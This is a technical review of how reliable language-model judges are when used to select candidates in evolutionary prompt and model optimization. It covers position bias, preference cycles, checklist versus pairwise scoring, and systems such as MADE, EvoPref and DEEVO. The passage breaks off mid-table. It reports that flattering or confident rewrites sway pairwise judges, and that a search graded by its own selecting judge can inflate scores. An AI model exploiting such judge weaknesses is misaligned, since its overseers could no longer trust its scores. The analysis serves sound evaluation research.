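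*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) shows where verdicts change between repeated runs. One of its judges returns a probability that an answer meets a written requirement, and anything above 0.5 counts as a yes. Over five passes through one test set, about 3 percent of the verdicts changed at least once, all on items whose average probability was within 0.1 of the 0.5 boundary. That judge scored answers one at a time, but a pairwise judge has a similar boundary where two replies seem equally good.

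### Why a stable judge can still be biased

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured the effects of repeating a match and of swapping the order of the replies separately, at temperature 0. Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, scored 0.992 for repeat reliability, where 1 means identical verdicts on every run. Its choices still split about 69 to 31 between the two positions, although every pair appeared in both orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.988, with a split of about 63 to 37. Repeating a match cannot replace swapping the replies, because a judge that always picks the same position also gives identical verdicts on every run.

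A judge's stability is also a poor sign that it agrees with people. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) compares two small judges that scored each response three times. Llama-3-8B gave identical scores 97.3 percent of the time and Qwen2.5-7B 92.3 percent, but Llama's scores correlated less well with human scores.

Most judges are less stable on harder questions. Norman and colleagues tested 16 judges on MT-Bench and on the harder JudgeBench, whose items have objectively correct answers. The median share of verdicts that changed with the order of the answers was 9 percent on MT-Bench and 17 percent on JudgeBench. For Llama 3.3 70B, it rose from 8 to 25 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed their verdicts less often on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench.

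### A cycle among three chatbots

A cycle can arise even if the judge never makes a mistake. Suppose the criteria are candour, usefulness and tact, and the judge prefers the reply that is better on two of the three. Three candidates rank as follows.

| Quality | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candour | A | B | C |
| Usefulness | B | C | A |
| Tact | C | A | B |

Candidate A beats B on candour and tact, B beats C on candour and usefulness, and C beats A on usefulness and tact. Repeating the matches or swapping the order of the replies doesn't change these verdicts. If the program runs a knockout, the overall winner depends on which two candidates meet first.

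| First match | Winner | Second match | Overall winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A | A against C | C |
| B against C | B | B against A | A |
| C against A | C | C against B | B |

The candidate that sits out the first match always wins. Comparing everyone with one fixed opponent has a similar problem, because the choice of opponent decides the winner. If the opponent is B, A wins and C loses, so A comes top. If the opponent is A, C comes top, and if the opponent is C, B comes top.

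Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and then C beats A. Each has one win and one loss, so the Bradley-Terry model gives them equal strengths. Elo, with K = 32 and starting ratings of 1000, gives A 998.5, B 1000.7 and C 1000.8. C leads because it won last, and a program that keeps only the highest-rated candidate would keep C.

If the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a search that replaces the loser of each match could cycle indefinitely. Starting from A, it could move to a child resembling C, then to one resembling B, and then to one resembling A. The log would show three improvements even though the search was back where it started.

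*Voting with the Graph* (2025) distinguishes cycles that come from competing criteria from those that come from random errors. The three matches within a trio have eight possible sets of results, two of which are cycles, so a judge that tossed a coin each time would produce a cycle in a quarter of trios. Collecting more verdicts removes the random cycles but not the others.

### How often judges produce cycles

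Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured contradictions among verdicts on 20 chatbots' answers to the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval, a benchmark of everyday requests. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo judged each pair of answers twice in each order, and the researchers averaged the probabilities that one answer was better. They counted an average between 0.475 and 0.525 as a tie.

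GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts contradicted each other on 4.0 percent of instructions when three chatbots differed widely in overall quality, and on 8.4 percent when all three were close. GPT-3.5-Turbo's verdicts contradicted each other on 21 to 23 percent of instructions regardless of how close the chatbots were.

Most of these contradictions involved ties rather than cycles. For example, A ties with B, B ties with C, and A beats C. Even an accurate judge could produce this result, because the gaps between A and B and between B and C may each be too small to notice while the gap between A and C is not. Without the tie category, GPT-4-Turbo's contradiction rate was 0.25 percent for the widely spaced trio and 2.9 percent for the close one. Counting ties changes the rates, but close trios produce more contradictions either way.

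Position bias accounts for much of the contradiction. In the close trio, 68 instructions produced contradictory verdicts, and in 67 of them the judge's preference within at least one pair changed with the order of the answers. Asking the judge to reason before its verdict, as the houseplant prompt does, made it less sensitive to order but raised the number of contradictions from 68 to 153. A checklist of questions without written reasoning lowered the number slightly, to 64. These counts come from one trio and a judge released in 2023, so a developer should test the effect of reasoning on her own judge.

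When verdicts were averaged over all 805 instructions, the 20 chatbots formed no cycles. A cycle appeared when Xu, Ruis and colleagues used a single verdict per pair, with the order chosen at random. Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B. Even with the fuller data, the ranking depended on the opponent. When the researchers ranked the models by win rate against each of the 20, only 20 percent of models kept the same rank every time. The ranking came closer to the human one when they had every model play every other and fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the results. After correction for length, Kendall's correlation with the human ranking, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, rose from 0.82 to 0.86.

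Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, counted only strict cycles. Four judges compared eight systems' summaries of 30 documents, which gives 56 trios of systems per document. When judging coherence, they produced cycles in 0.8 to 4.1 percent of trios. The cycles were concentrated in certain documents. Between a third and half of the documents had at least one, and for fluency the share reached two thirds with one judge. On its worst document, Mistral-Small produced cycles in 30 percent of trios, above the 25 percent expected from random verdicts. Removing the cycles by reversing as few verdicts as possible did not consistently bring the ranking closer to the human one. For a developer, the concentration of cycles suggests looking at results for each test message, since a few messages may produce most of the contradictions.

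### Pair difficulty

Brocai and Becker (2026) argue in *Pair Difficulty Matters* that choosing the judge with the fewest contradictions can mean rejecting good judges when the aim is to recover the ranking people would give.

The argument starts from the Bradley-Terry model. If two texts differ in strength by 0.1, the better one should win 52.5 percent of the time, so a reversed verdict is nearly as likely as a correct one and is little evidence about the judge. If they differ by 3, the better one should win 95 percent of the time. A reversed verdict is then 20 times less likely than a correct one and pulls the estimated strengths much further in the wrong direction, but a simple count of reversals gives it the same weight as a reversal between nearly equal texts.

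To test this, the researchers needed texts that people had already rated individually, so they used school texts instead of chatbot replies. One set had 200 reading excerpts from the CLEAR collection, in which teachers had compared pairs and chosen the text that was easier for students to understand. The other had 200 tenth-grade essays from the ASAP 2.0 collection, which people had graded from 1 to 6. Six small judges compared pairs in both orders. The researchers measured each pair's difficulty by the gap between its two human ratings and divided the pairs into quarters by that gap.

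The table shows how often each judge chose the same text in both orders, for the closest and the most distant quarter of pairs. The ranking columns give the correlation between the judge's final ranking and the human one.

| Judge | CLEAR, close | CLEAR, distant | CLEAR, ranking | ASAP, close | ASAP, distant | ASAP, ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 72% | 90% | 0.69 | 74% | 85% | 0.68 |
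| GPT-5.4-mini | 66% | 96% | 0.83 | 62% | 84% | 0.67 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 70% | 92% | 0.76 | 65% | 94% | 0.73 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 73% | 97% | 0.79 | 77% | 94% | 0.69 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 9% | 46% | 0.68 | 19% | 53% | 0.67 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 57% | 96% | 0.83 | 78% | 95% | 0.74 |

On CLEAR, these rates imply that the closest quarter of pairs accounted for 29 to 45 percent of each judge's reversals, and the most distant quarter for 4 to 17 percent. The share of strict cycles rounded to zero for every judge. Most contradictory trios had two ties and one clear win.

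On CLEAR, Gemma-3-4B kept its choice in only 22 percent of all pairs when the order of the two texts was swapped, compared with 78 percent for GPT-5.4-nano, but their final rankings were about equally accurate. The program treated a verdict that changed with the order as a draw, and the remaining verdicts were enough to sort the texts roughly.

Across the 12 combinations of judge and text collection, the accuracy of the final ranking had a correlation of 0.90 with consistency on distant pairs, 0.25 with consistency on close pairs, and 0.56 with consistency on all pairs. Only the first correlation was statistically significant. With just 12 data points, however, the correlation of 0.56 could easily reflect a real relationship, so overall consistency may still help somewhat in choosing a judge.

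The rate of agreement with people on individual pairs has the same weakness, because it doesn't show how far apart the misjudged texts are. Brocai and Becker simulated judges that all matched the human verdict in exactly 60 percent of pairs but disagreed with it on different pairs. The rankings got worse as more of the disagreements fell on texts far apart in quality. Swapping two neighbours barely changes a ranking, while putting one of the worst texts above one of the best changes it a lot.

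The argument is persuasive for sorting a varied collection, but an evolutionary search only needs to find the best few candidates. Suppose a judge ranks 20 chatbots perfectly except that it puts the top five in random order. Its ranking would have an average correlation of about 0.98 with the true one, but it would not help in choosing among those five. Brocai and Becker themselves say that close pairs will matter more as judges improve and the things they compare become more alike.

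### Judge-made ratings and human ones

*JudgeArena*, a software package for testing judges, comes with a comparison on actual chatbots. Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeArena*, took 2,000 Chatbot Arena matches among 20 models and replaced the human votes with verdicts from Gemma 4 31B, an open Google model. The judge scores both replies from 0 to 10, and the program converts the difference into a probability:

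P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.3 × (score of A − score of B)))

A score of 10 against 9 becomes a win probability of 0.57, and 10 against 1 becomes 0.94. The Bradley-Terry fit uses these probabilities instead of plain wins and losses, so a narrow preference counts for less than a strong one. This lowered the error.

The resulting ratings differed from those based on human votes by 54 Elo points per model on average. By the Elo formula, an error of that size could make one of two equal chatbots look about 58 percent likely to win. If the errors in two chatbots' ratings are independent and follow a bell curve, and their true ratings differ by 54 points, they would appear in the wrong order about 29 percent of the time. Some of the 54 points is probably sampling error, since 2,000 matches give each model about 200 at most. The ratings would be good enough to discard a chatbot that is 300 points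 worse than the rest, but not to choose between a parent and a slightly better child.

Lushtaku and colleagues found that their judges' rankings of 20 models correlated less well with human rankings than earlier studies had reported. They attribute this to the models being strong and closely matched. The correlations were 0.67 to 0.78 for judges using the package's own prompt, and the confidence intervals were wide, running from 0.36 to 0.91 for Gemma 4 31B.

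A different judge can produce a very different ranking. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, gave 4,000 Chatbot Arena matches among nine systems to five recent judges, in both answer orders. The rankings from Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, both cheap models, each had a Kendall correlation of 0.89 with the human ranking. Those from Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each had 0.67, and the one from GPT-6 Luna had 0.17. Han and Kim point out that these correlations show how closely each judge's preferences match those of the site's visitors, not how correct its verdicts are.

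They also tested how many verdicts each judge needed to find the system that people preferred, using the 23 pairs in which the human win rate was at least 60 percent, which left out the nearest ties. Haiku and Flash-Lite needed only 25 verdicts on 22 of the pairs. At every sample size tested, up to 100 verdicts, Opus failed to settle on the human choice in eight pairs and Luna in 16. On some of those pairs the judge preferred the other system.

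In this study, the judges that most often gave the same result when a match was repeated also produced the most accurate rankings. Flash-Lite gave the same result in all three repeats of every match tested, while Luna did so in 81 percent of matches. Stability under swapping did not follow the same pattern, since Opus was the most stable and Haiku the second least. Five judges are too few to confirm a link between repeatability and accuracy, but the result is a reason to measure repeatability as well as consistency on distant pairs.

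### What changes as a population converges

None of these studies followed a judge through an evolutionary run, so what follows is an inference. Early in a run, the candidates are built on different ideas and some are plainly bad, so many matches are easy to judge. Selection then removes the weak candidates and fills the population with relatives of the strong ones. The matches become near-ties, and a judge that did well on a varied set of chatbots may fail late in the run even though it has not changed.

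When the gap in strength between two candidates is a tenth as large, finding the better one takes roughly a hundred times as many verdicts. If they differ in strength by 2, the better one wins 88 percent of matches, and the majority of three verdicts is right 96 percent of the time. If they differ by 0.2, or about 35 Elo points, the better one wins 55 percent of matches, and it takes about 270 verdicts for the majority to be right 95 percent of the time.

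That calculation assumes that the judge's errors are random. If the judge instead gives long replies a constant advantage of 0.3, a better but shorter reply still wins 85 percent of the time in the early match. In the late match it wins only 47.5 percent of the time, so a bias that was harmless in the first generation now makes the worse candidate slightly more likely to survive.

A wrong choice between near-equals does little harm, since the rejected candidate was only slightly better. Some matches also remain easy in late generations, because rewriting a prompt sometimes damages it. But late progress consists of small improvements, and if the judge cannot detect them, the search drifts among equally good candidates while still using up its budget.

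The developer can check whether the judge still separates similar candidates by saving pairs from late generations, collecting human votes on their replies, and testing the judge on those pairs instead of on the varied set she started with. She can also look for a warning sign without new human votes, using the matches that the program already runs in both orders. If the share of verdicts that change with the order rises from one generation to the next, the remaining candidates are probably becoming too similar for the judge to separate.

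## Written criteria: one overall choice or many yes-or-no requirements

The houseplant prompt left the judge to decide whether an overconfident reply was worse than an evasive one. A developer can make that decision instead by splitting the criterion into yes-or-no requirements. The judge then usually gives each reply a pointwise score, which many researchers consider less reliable than a pairwise verdict.

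### How MADE marks an answer

Zhao and colleagues built their system, MADE (Multi-Agent Decomposed Evolution), around yes-or-no requirements. It evolves single answers, such as a piece of software, a text or a chart, rather than chatbots. First, a language model breaks the user's instruction into separate requirements. The single question of whether a chart is good becomes several, such as whether it is a scatter plot and whether it has a title. Another model, the creator, writes the starting population of answers. The program discards any answer whose code fails to run.

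The judge marks every requirement 0 or 1 and describes the answer's faults in words. Fitness is the average mark:

fitness = (v_1 + v_2 + … + v_k) / k

Here v_i is the mark for requirement i and k is the number of requirements, so an answer that meets eight out of ten has a fitness of 0.8. The program copies the best answers into the next generation unchanged and takes the top half of the population as parents. The creator makes each child by rewriting a parent to address the judge's complaints about it. The run ends when an answer meets every requirement or no rounds are left.

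The average gives every requirement the same weight, so whoever writes the list decides how much each quality counts by how many requirements they write about it. Suppose the houseplant list has two requirements about usefulness (name a likely cause, give the user something to do) and one about uncertainty (do not present a guess as a fact). The overconfident reply meets two of the three and the evasive reply meets one. If the list instead has one requirement about usefulness and two about uncertainty, the evasive reply meets two and the overconfident reply meets one.

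### What MADE's results measure

The creator was gpt-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, and the judge was the stronger gpt-4o. MADE beat its baseline on all four benchmarks, using four answers per generation and three rounds of evolution.

| Benchmark | Measure | Comparison | Comparison's score | MADE's score | Final scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DevAI (software) | Requirements met | GPT-Pilot | 39.9% | 61.9% | None named |
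| InfoBench, hard set (instructions with many constraints) | Answers meeting every requirement | One attempt by gpt-4.1-nano | 72% | 95% | None named |
| BigGen (reasoning, planning and other abilities) | Average score, 1 to 5 | One attempt by gpt-4.1-nano | 4.28 | 4.90 | MADE's judge |
| MatPlotBench (charts) | Similarity to a reference chart, 0 to 100 | One attempt by gpt-4.1-mini | 46.2 | 59.9 | MADE's judge |

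The DevAI figures compare evolved MADE with GPT-Pilot, a separate programming agent, rather than with MADE before evolution. The best of MADE's first four answers already met 48.5 percent of the requirements, so evolution added only 13.4 of the 22 percentage points. MADE completely solved two of the 55 tasks before evolution and one after, while GPT-Pilot solved three. A difference of one task is too small to show a decline, but a search that maximizes the average score can meet more requirements without finishing more programs.

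On InfoBench, MADE's answers were slightly shorter than the single attempts, so padding does not explain the gain. But they cost almost five times as much to produce, and Zhao and colleagues did not compare them with the best of several independent attempts at the same total cost.

The larger problem is that the judge that had selected the answers also did the final scoring on BigGen and MatPlotBench. On MatPlotBench, it compared each chart with a reference picture, which gives the score some outside basis. For DevAI and InfoBench, Zhao and colleagues name no separate scorer. According to *Prosa* (2026), InfoBench breaks each instruction into pass-or-fail requirements and scores an answer by the share it meets. MADE calculates fitness in the same way, so the search may have been optimizing something very close to the test.

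When the same judge both selects and grades answers, any failures it overlooks count as successes. Suppose every answer fails exactly one requirement and the judge overlooks that failure 10 percent of the time. A search that tries up to ten answers and stops at the first perfect mark finds one 65 percent of the time, even though no answer is better than the rest. MADE's results are therefore good evidence that evolution raises a judge's marks, but weaker evidence that it improves the software and texts.

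When the creator received only the judge's numerical score, without the written complaints, the MatPlotBench result fell from 59.9 to 54.3, so the complaints account for about 40 percent of the gain over a single attempt. But Zhao and colleagues did not run MADE with undivided criteria, so their results cannot show whether splitting the instruction helped.

### Does splitting the criteria make a judge more accurate?

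Splitting broad criteria into checklist items can make judges agree more closely. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a benchmark of unsolved biomedical questions, first had judges score answers on a few broad dimensions, and the rank correlation between their scores was 0.35. When the judges instead used a checklist for each question, fixed before grading began, the correlation rose to 0.82. The researchers left the comparison with human experts for future work.

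That comparison matters because judges can agree on the wrong answer. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tested whether a language model could clarify 75 narrow criteria across three datasets without human ratings to guide it. With the clearer criteria, the five judges agreed more with each other but no more with people.

The content of the requirements may matter more than their format. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), judges had to accept correct reports and reject flawed ones. Using six hand-written checks, they passed 95.8 percent of the correct reports when the checks were a yes-or-no list and 97.9 percent when the same checks were a single paragraph, and they caught every flaw in both formats. Using a checklist written by a model, they passed between 0 and 4.2 percent of the correct reports, depending on the judge.

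Those reports had to pass every check, so small error rates compounded. If a correct report passes each of twelve checks 90 percent of the time, and the errors are independent, it passes all twelve only 28 percent of the time. MADE's requirements also come from a model, but averaging limits the effect of a bad one. A requirement no answer can meet lowers every candidate's fitness equally and leaves the ranking unchanged. But the judge would still list the unmet requirement as a fault, and the creator would keep rewriting good answers to try to meet it.

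People can write the requirements instead, but this takes a lot of work. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, cites HealthBench, a medical benchmark for which physicians wrote 48,562 yes-or-no criteria.

Human graders and judges also agree more often on yes-or-no marks than on finer ones. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), three judges' marks for research reports scored 0.72 to 0.76 for agreement with people's, where 1 is perfect. Adding a third mark for partial credit lowered the scores to between 0.53 and 0.57. The researchers conclude that partial credit is ambiguous, but graders also match by luck less often with three options than with two.

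*Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that separate criteria can improve accuracy. It compared LinkedIn's evaluator with human labels on 100 support chats. The evaluator agreed with the labels 87 percent of the time when it scored several qualities separately, and 67 percent when it gave one overall score. Most of the improvement came from scoring whether LinkedIn's help articles supported the chatbot's claims. Agreement fell to 76 percent without that score, but dropped by only one point without the score for completeness. Unlike the editing model in *Agreement Without Alignment*, LinkedIn's evaluator also had human annotations to calibrate it.

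A checklist of ten yes-or-no requirements allows only eleven fitness values, and once several candidates meet all ten, the program cannot rank them. A pairwise judge can still choose between them.

### The case for pairwise verdicts

In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score replies on a scale of 0 to 100, with four replies to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and 67 percent of pairs of replies tied. Landesberg then had it compare 7,000 pairs directly and checked both methods against reference scores supplied with the data. He measured recovery, the share of the possible improvement over random choice that a method achieves.

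| Method | Ties | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise scores | 59.8% | 21.1% |
| Pairwise verdicts | 3.9% | 61.2% |

When GPT-5 gave two replies the same score but the reference scores differed, it picked the better reply in a pairwise comparison about 78 percent of the time. GPT-5 could evidently detect differences that its scores did not show.

*PersEvalBench* (2026), which tests whether judges can tell when a chatbot uses a person's history appropriately, supports the same conclusion. Across 403 pairs of replies, the average judge, scoring each reply separately, gave the better one a higher score in 63.0 percent of cases, tied the two in 35.9 percent and got the order wrong in 1.1 percent. Pairwise verdicts were right in 89.0 percent. Breaking the ties at random would raise the accuracy of separate scoring to about 81 percent, so the pairwise advantage is closer to 8 points than to 26.

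That advantage can disappear when token use is taken into account. Landesberg did this in a stricter test that compared every pair among four replies, and pairwise judging did worse than pointwise scoring with both GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.

### Style in a forced choice

Pairwise judges also choose a winner when there is little reason to. Yagubyan's two judges regularly preferred one answer to the other, even though when they scored the same answers separately, the scores differed on average by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10.

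In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) recorded which answer each judge preferred in pairs of MT-Bench answers. They then had a language model rewrite the losing answer to sound more confident, more elaborate or more flattering, with instructions not to change the facts. The rewriting reversed about 35 percent of pairwise preferences, but only 9 percent of the preferences implied by pointwise scores.

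They also compared pairs of replies that followed the same formatting instructions equally well, so the correct result was a tie. Pointwise scores tied in 85 to 93 percent of pairs, depending on the judge. Pairwise judges declared a tie in 2 to 7 percent, even though the prompt offered that option.

A further test suggests that the low reversal rate of pointwise scores is not due to insensitivity. Both methods usually ranked a reply that broke some of its formatting instructions below one that followed them all. When the faulty reply had broken one or two of three instructions, making it more assertive sharply reduced pairwise accuracy, while pointwise accuracy stayed steady. But a broken instruction is a larger fault than many of the differences between a parent and a child. The figures also may not apply to frontier judges, because the test used four open models from the Llama and Qwen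 families.

Tripathi's results are compatible with Landesberg's. When pointwise scores tie, a pairwise judge usually still picks a winner. That choice is often right when the replies differ in quality, but style can decide it when they differ in little else. An evolving population contains both kinds of pair, and a prompt that produces confident phrasing can pass that trait to its children.

### When recalibration removes the advantage

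Huang and Zhou (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, compared direct rating with pairwise comparison on 232 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. GPT-4o-mini read the abstracts, rated each paper from 1 to 10, and separately compared papers in pairs. A program converted the pairwise verdicts into Elo ratings on the same scale. Papers rated 6 or higher counted as accepted. Of the papers that human reviewers had scored below 6, direct rating rejected 4.3 percent and Elo rejected 66.4 percent.

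Yet the two methods ordered the papers almost equally well, with rank correlations with the reviewers' scores of 0.42 for direct rating and 0.41 for Elo. GPT-4o-mini had given nearly every paper a rating between 6 and 8. Huang and Zhou corrected for this by moving each method's cut-off until it rejected the same share of papers as the reviewers did.

Huang and Zhou applied this correction to all 11,513 submissions with reviewers' scores and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. Direct rating reached 0.112 with about a quarter as many model calls as Elo, which reached 0.079. On the smaller sample, they also equalized the number of calls by averaging five direct ratings per paper. This raised the correlation for direct rating to 0.48, compared with 0.41 for Elo.

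An evolutionary search that keeps the top half of its population needs only the order of the candidates, not a cut-off score, so inflated ratings are harmless if they preserve that order. Ties are a problem, and 87 of the 232 papers shared the highest direct rating. Averaging repeated ratings can separate some tied candidates, and a developer can collect many ratings with the calls that pairwise comparison would use. With 20 candidates and one test message, comparing every pair in both orders takes 380 calls, enough to rate each candidate 19 times.

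The study does not show that direct rating is always better. Huang and Zhou updated Elo ratings one match at a time, and they note that a Bradley-Terry fit would have made better use of the same verdicts. The best method also depended on the model. Llama 3.3-70B did best with a tournament of pairwise matches, while GPT-oss-120B did best when it scored five papers together. All the methods were poor at judging papers, and on the full set none was more accurate than rejecting every submission.

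The evidence does not support a general rule that pairwise judging is more reliable. A developer should test both methods on pairs from her own search, at equal cost, and include some pairs that differ only in style.

### Combining several criteria

If the judge scores several criteria separately, the program still has to select which candidates survive. It usually uses a weighted sum, multiplying each score by a weight and adding the results. It can instead keep every candidate that no other candidate dominates. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one.

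The table shows four invented candidates and two sets of weights, given in the order of the criteria.

| Candidate | Helpful | Harmless | Honest | Sum, weights 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | Sum, weights 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.750 | 0.730 |
| X | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.745 | 0.770 |
| Y | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.755 | 0.755 |
| Z | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.705 | 0.705 |

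Y ranks first under the first set of weights, and X ranks first under the second. Y dominates Z regardless of the weights because it is better on all three criteria, so the program drops Z and keeps the others.

Under a weighted sum, a compromise candidate may also never rank first, whatever the weights, even if no other candidate dominates it. Suppose one specialist scores 0.9 and 0.5 on two criteria, another scores 0.5 and 0.9, and a third candidate scores 0.65 on both. If the weights add up to 1, the third candidate always gets 0.65, while at least one specialist gets 0.70 or more.

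Dominance stops being useful when there are many criteria. If scores on different criteria are unrelated, a given candidate beats another on every criterion one time in eight when there are three criteria, and one time in 1,024 when there are ten. With that many criteria, almost every candidate would survive, so a search that uses dominance needs another rule for choosing among them.

### EvoPref: adapters with three scores

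Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *EvoPref*, used dominance to evolve a chatbot's behaviour through its weights. Each candidate was an adapter for Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The program kept a population of 32 adapters over 50 generations. It made children by adding random noise to a parent's weights and, in 30 percent of cases, by mixing two adapters.

Selection favoured candidates that fewer others dominated. Among candidates tied on that count, it favoured those with fewer near neighbours in the space of scores, which kept the population varied. A separate archive divided that space into 1,000 cells and stored at most one adapter in each.

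The three criteria were helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, but no judge read a description of them or compared two replies. Each criterion had its own pointwise scorer:

- For helpfulness, a reward model, which is a model trained to predict human preferences, scored the replies.
- For harmlessness, Llama Guard 3, a language model trained to detect unsafe text, classified them as safe or unsafe.
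- For honesty, the program measured accuracy on 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

EvoPref is therefore evidence about combining criteria and evolving weights, and it does not test pairwise judging.

Guo, Wu and Yiu mainly claim that EvoPref produces greater variety. They divided prompts into 50 clusters and counted those on which a method was more than 60 percent accurate. EvoPref covered 82.5 percent of the clusters, compared with 72.5 percent for an evolutionary method that used a weighted sum and 70.0 percent for ORPO, a standard training method. When they removed the preference for candidates with few near neighbours, EvoPref's coverage fell to 70.0 percent, below the weighted sum, so dominance alone does not explain the lead. Part of the lead may also arise because EvoPref produces an archive of more than 100 adapters, while the other two methods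 produce one model each.

Llama Guard was used both to guide selection and to grade the final safety test, and the full TruthfulQA test included the 100 honesty questions used in selection. On two benchmarks not used in selection, the gains over ORPO were small, with scores of 75.5 versus 75.0 percent on RewardBench and 7.62 versus 7.58 out of 10 on MT-Bench. No people evaluated the replies.

### LinkedIn: rules that no score can outweigh

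A weighted sum lets a candidate make up for a failure on one criterion with strength on others, and dominance can keep a specialist with an unacceptable weakness. Wang and colleagues prevent both by treating LinkedIn's business rules as fixed limits. The program drops any system prompt that breaks a rule, or gives it a fitness of zero, however well it scores otherwise.

The candidates are system prompts for a customer-support chatbot whose underlying model stays the same. A language model writes the first prompts from the business rules. The program runs each prompt on a set of examples, and a scoring function calculates its fitness from automated checks and pointwise verdicts by language-model judges. The best prompts survive, and a model fills the remaining places by blending pairs of them and altering the results.

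Wang and colleagues tested the evolutionary step on 30 messages that the chatbot had to either answer from the help pages or pass to a human consultant. The correct choices were known, so this test needed no judge. After two generations, the average accuracy of the prompts had risen from 62.6 to 68.0 percent. The best prompt got 22 messages right, up from 20, but a gain of two messages could easily be luck.

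A larger two-week test randomly assigned users to the complete new system or LinkedIn's existing chatbot. The share of product and technical conversations that ended without a human agent rose from 33.7 to 42.7 percent, and the share of cancellation requests completed without one rose from 61.9 to 66.6 percent. Users who give up could inflate the first figure, but customer satisfaction did not fall. On a separate set of 356 labelled cases, the new system sent 68.8 percent to the correct human team, up from 38.2 percent.

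Those results do not depend on a judge's opinion, so they are stronger evidence than MADE's scores that the product improved. But the new system also changed how the chatbot searched the help pages, and the experiment did not test the evolved prompts separately.

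## DEEVO: evolving assistant prompts through debates and Elo ratings

DEEVO (debate-driven evolutionary prompt optimization) selects system prompts using only pairwise verdicts, whereas LinkedIn's program scored each prompt separately. Nair and colleagues built it at Amazon and tested the evolved prompts on customer-service conversations with known answers. They give the judge no written criteria, unlike the developer in the houseplant example. Two instances of a model argue over which reply is better, and another model call picks the winner based on their argument.

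### One generation

Each run in the experiments starts with ten randomly generated prompts, all with an Elo rating of 1000. The program pairs them at random for five matches. For each match, it draws one input from the task, and the same model answers it once with each prompt.

The program then assigns one model instance to defend reply A and another to defend reply B. It instructs each to praise its own reply, attack the other, answer criticism and never switch sides. In the published code, both give an opening statement and then go through three rounds of rebuttal, with access to all earlier rounds. A final model call acts as the judge and picks the winner, and the program updates both ratings with the Elo formula.

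Next, a model reads the transcript and combines the two prompts into a child. The child takes more from the winner, but it can also keep instructions from the loser if they did well in the debate. With a probability of 0.4, a model also mutates the child by adding, rewriting or deleting an instruction, or by reorganizing the text. Five matches produce five children, about two of them mutated. The program reserves some places in the next population for children and fills the rest with the highest-rated prompts. After five generations, it returns the prompt with the highest rating.

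Going by the published code, a match takes 12.4 model calls on average: two replies, eight debate statements, one verdict, one crossover and 0.4 mutations. A full run needs about 310 calls but produces only 25 verdicts, each based on a single input. Even a prompt that survives the whole run plays only five matches, too few to rule out luck as the reason for its record.

### What the debaters argue about

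Nair and colleagues print a debate from ABCD, a dataset of customer-service conversations at a clothing retailer. The debate is over two replies to a customer who asked about a shirt. Reply A is open-ended, while reply B works through a fixed structure before recommending a next step. The debaters mostly discuss that difference, crediting A with flexibility and rapport and B with thoroughness, and their second round of rebuttals largely repeats the first. They say B's recommendation suits the customer's question well, but they never compare it with a recommendation from A.

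The prompt DEEVO evolved for ABCD specifies a reply in seven labelled sections, from an analysis of the customer to phrases for building rapport. This structure may well help, since a model that identifies the customer's problem first could choose the right action more often. But a debate about format would favour the structured reply even if its recommendation were wrong.

The program also judges each match in only one order, and the statement for reply B always comes last in the transcript. Random pairing prevents this order from favouring the same prompt every time, but any position bias still makes individual verdicts less reliable.

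*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) established what each model believed, then calculated separate Elo ratings for debates in which it argued for and against those beliefs. Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 had nearly identical ratings when they argued for what they believed, but Claude's overall rating was much lower because it did much worse when arguing against its beliefs. DEEVO assigns sides without regard to belief, so the reply the model already likes less probably gets the weaker defence. This is useful if the model's first impression is right, but if the model simply likes structured replies, the debate is likely to reinforce that preference.

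### Results on questions with known answers

DEEVO's main rival is SPO, a method designed to be cheap (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Self-Supervised Prompt Optimization*). SPO keeps one best prompt instead of a population with ratings, and a model writes one challenger per round. A model answers the same three questions with each prompt, and a judge compares the two sets of answers four times in random order. If the challenger wins, it replaces the best prompt. SPO runs for ten rounds of eight calls, or 80 calls in total, and costs an average of 15 cents per dataset.

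The table gives accuracy on ABCD and F1 scores (a measure similar to accuracy) on BBH-Navigate, which tests whether a model can tell if a series of steps and turns leads back to the starting point. The last column gives the scores that Xiang and colleagues published earlier for a different model.

| Method | ABCD, as reported with DEEVO | Navigate, as reported with DEEVO (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | Navigate, as reported with SPO (GPT-4o-mini) |
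|---|---|---|---|
| No optimization | 68.5 | 91.3 | 91.3 |
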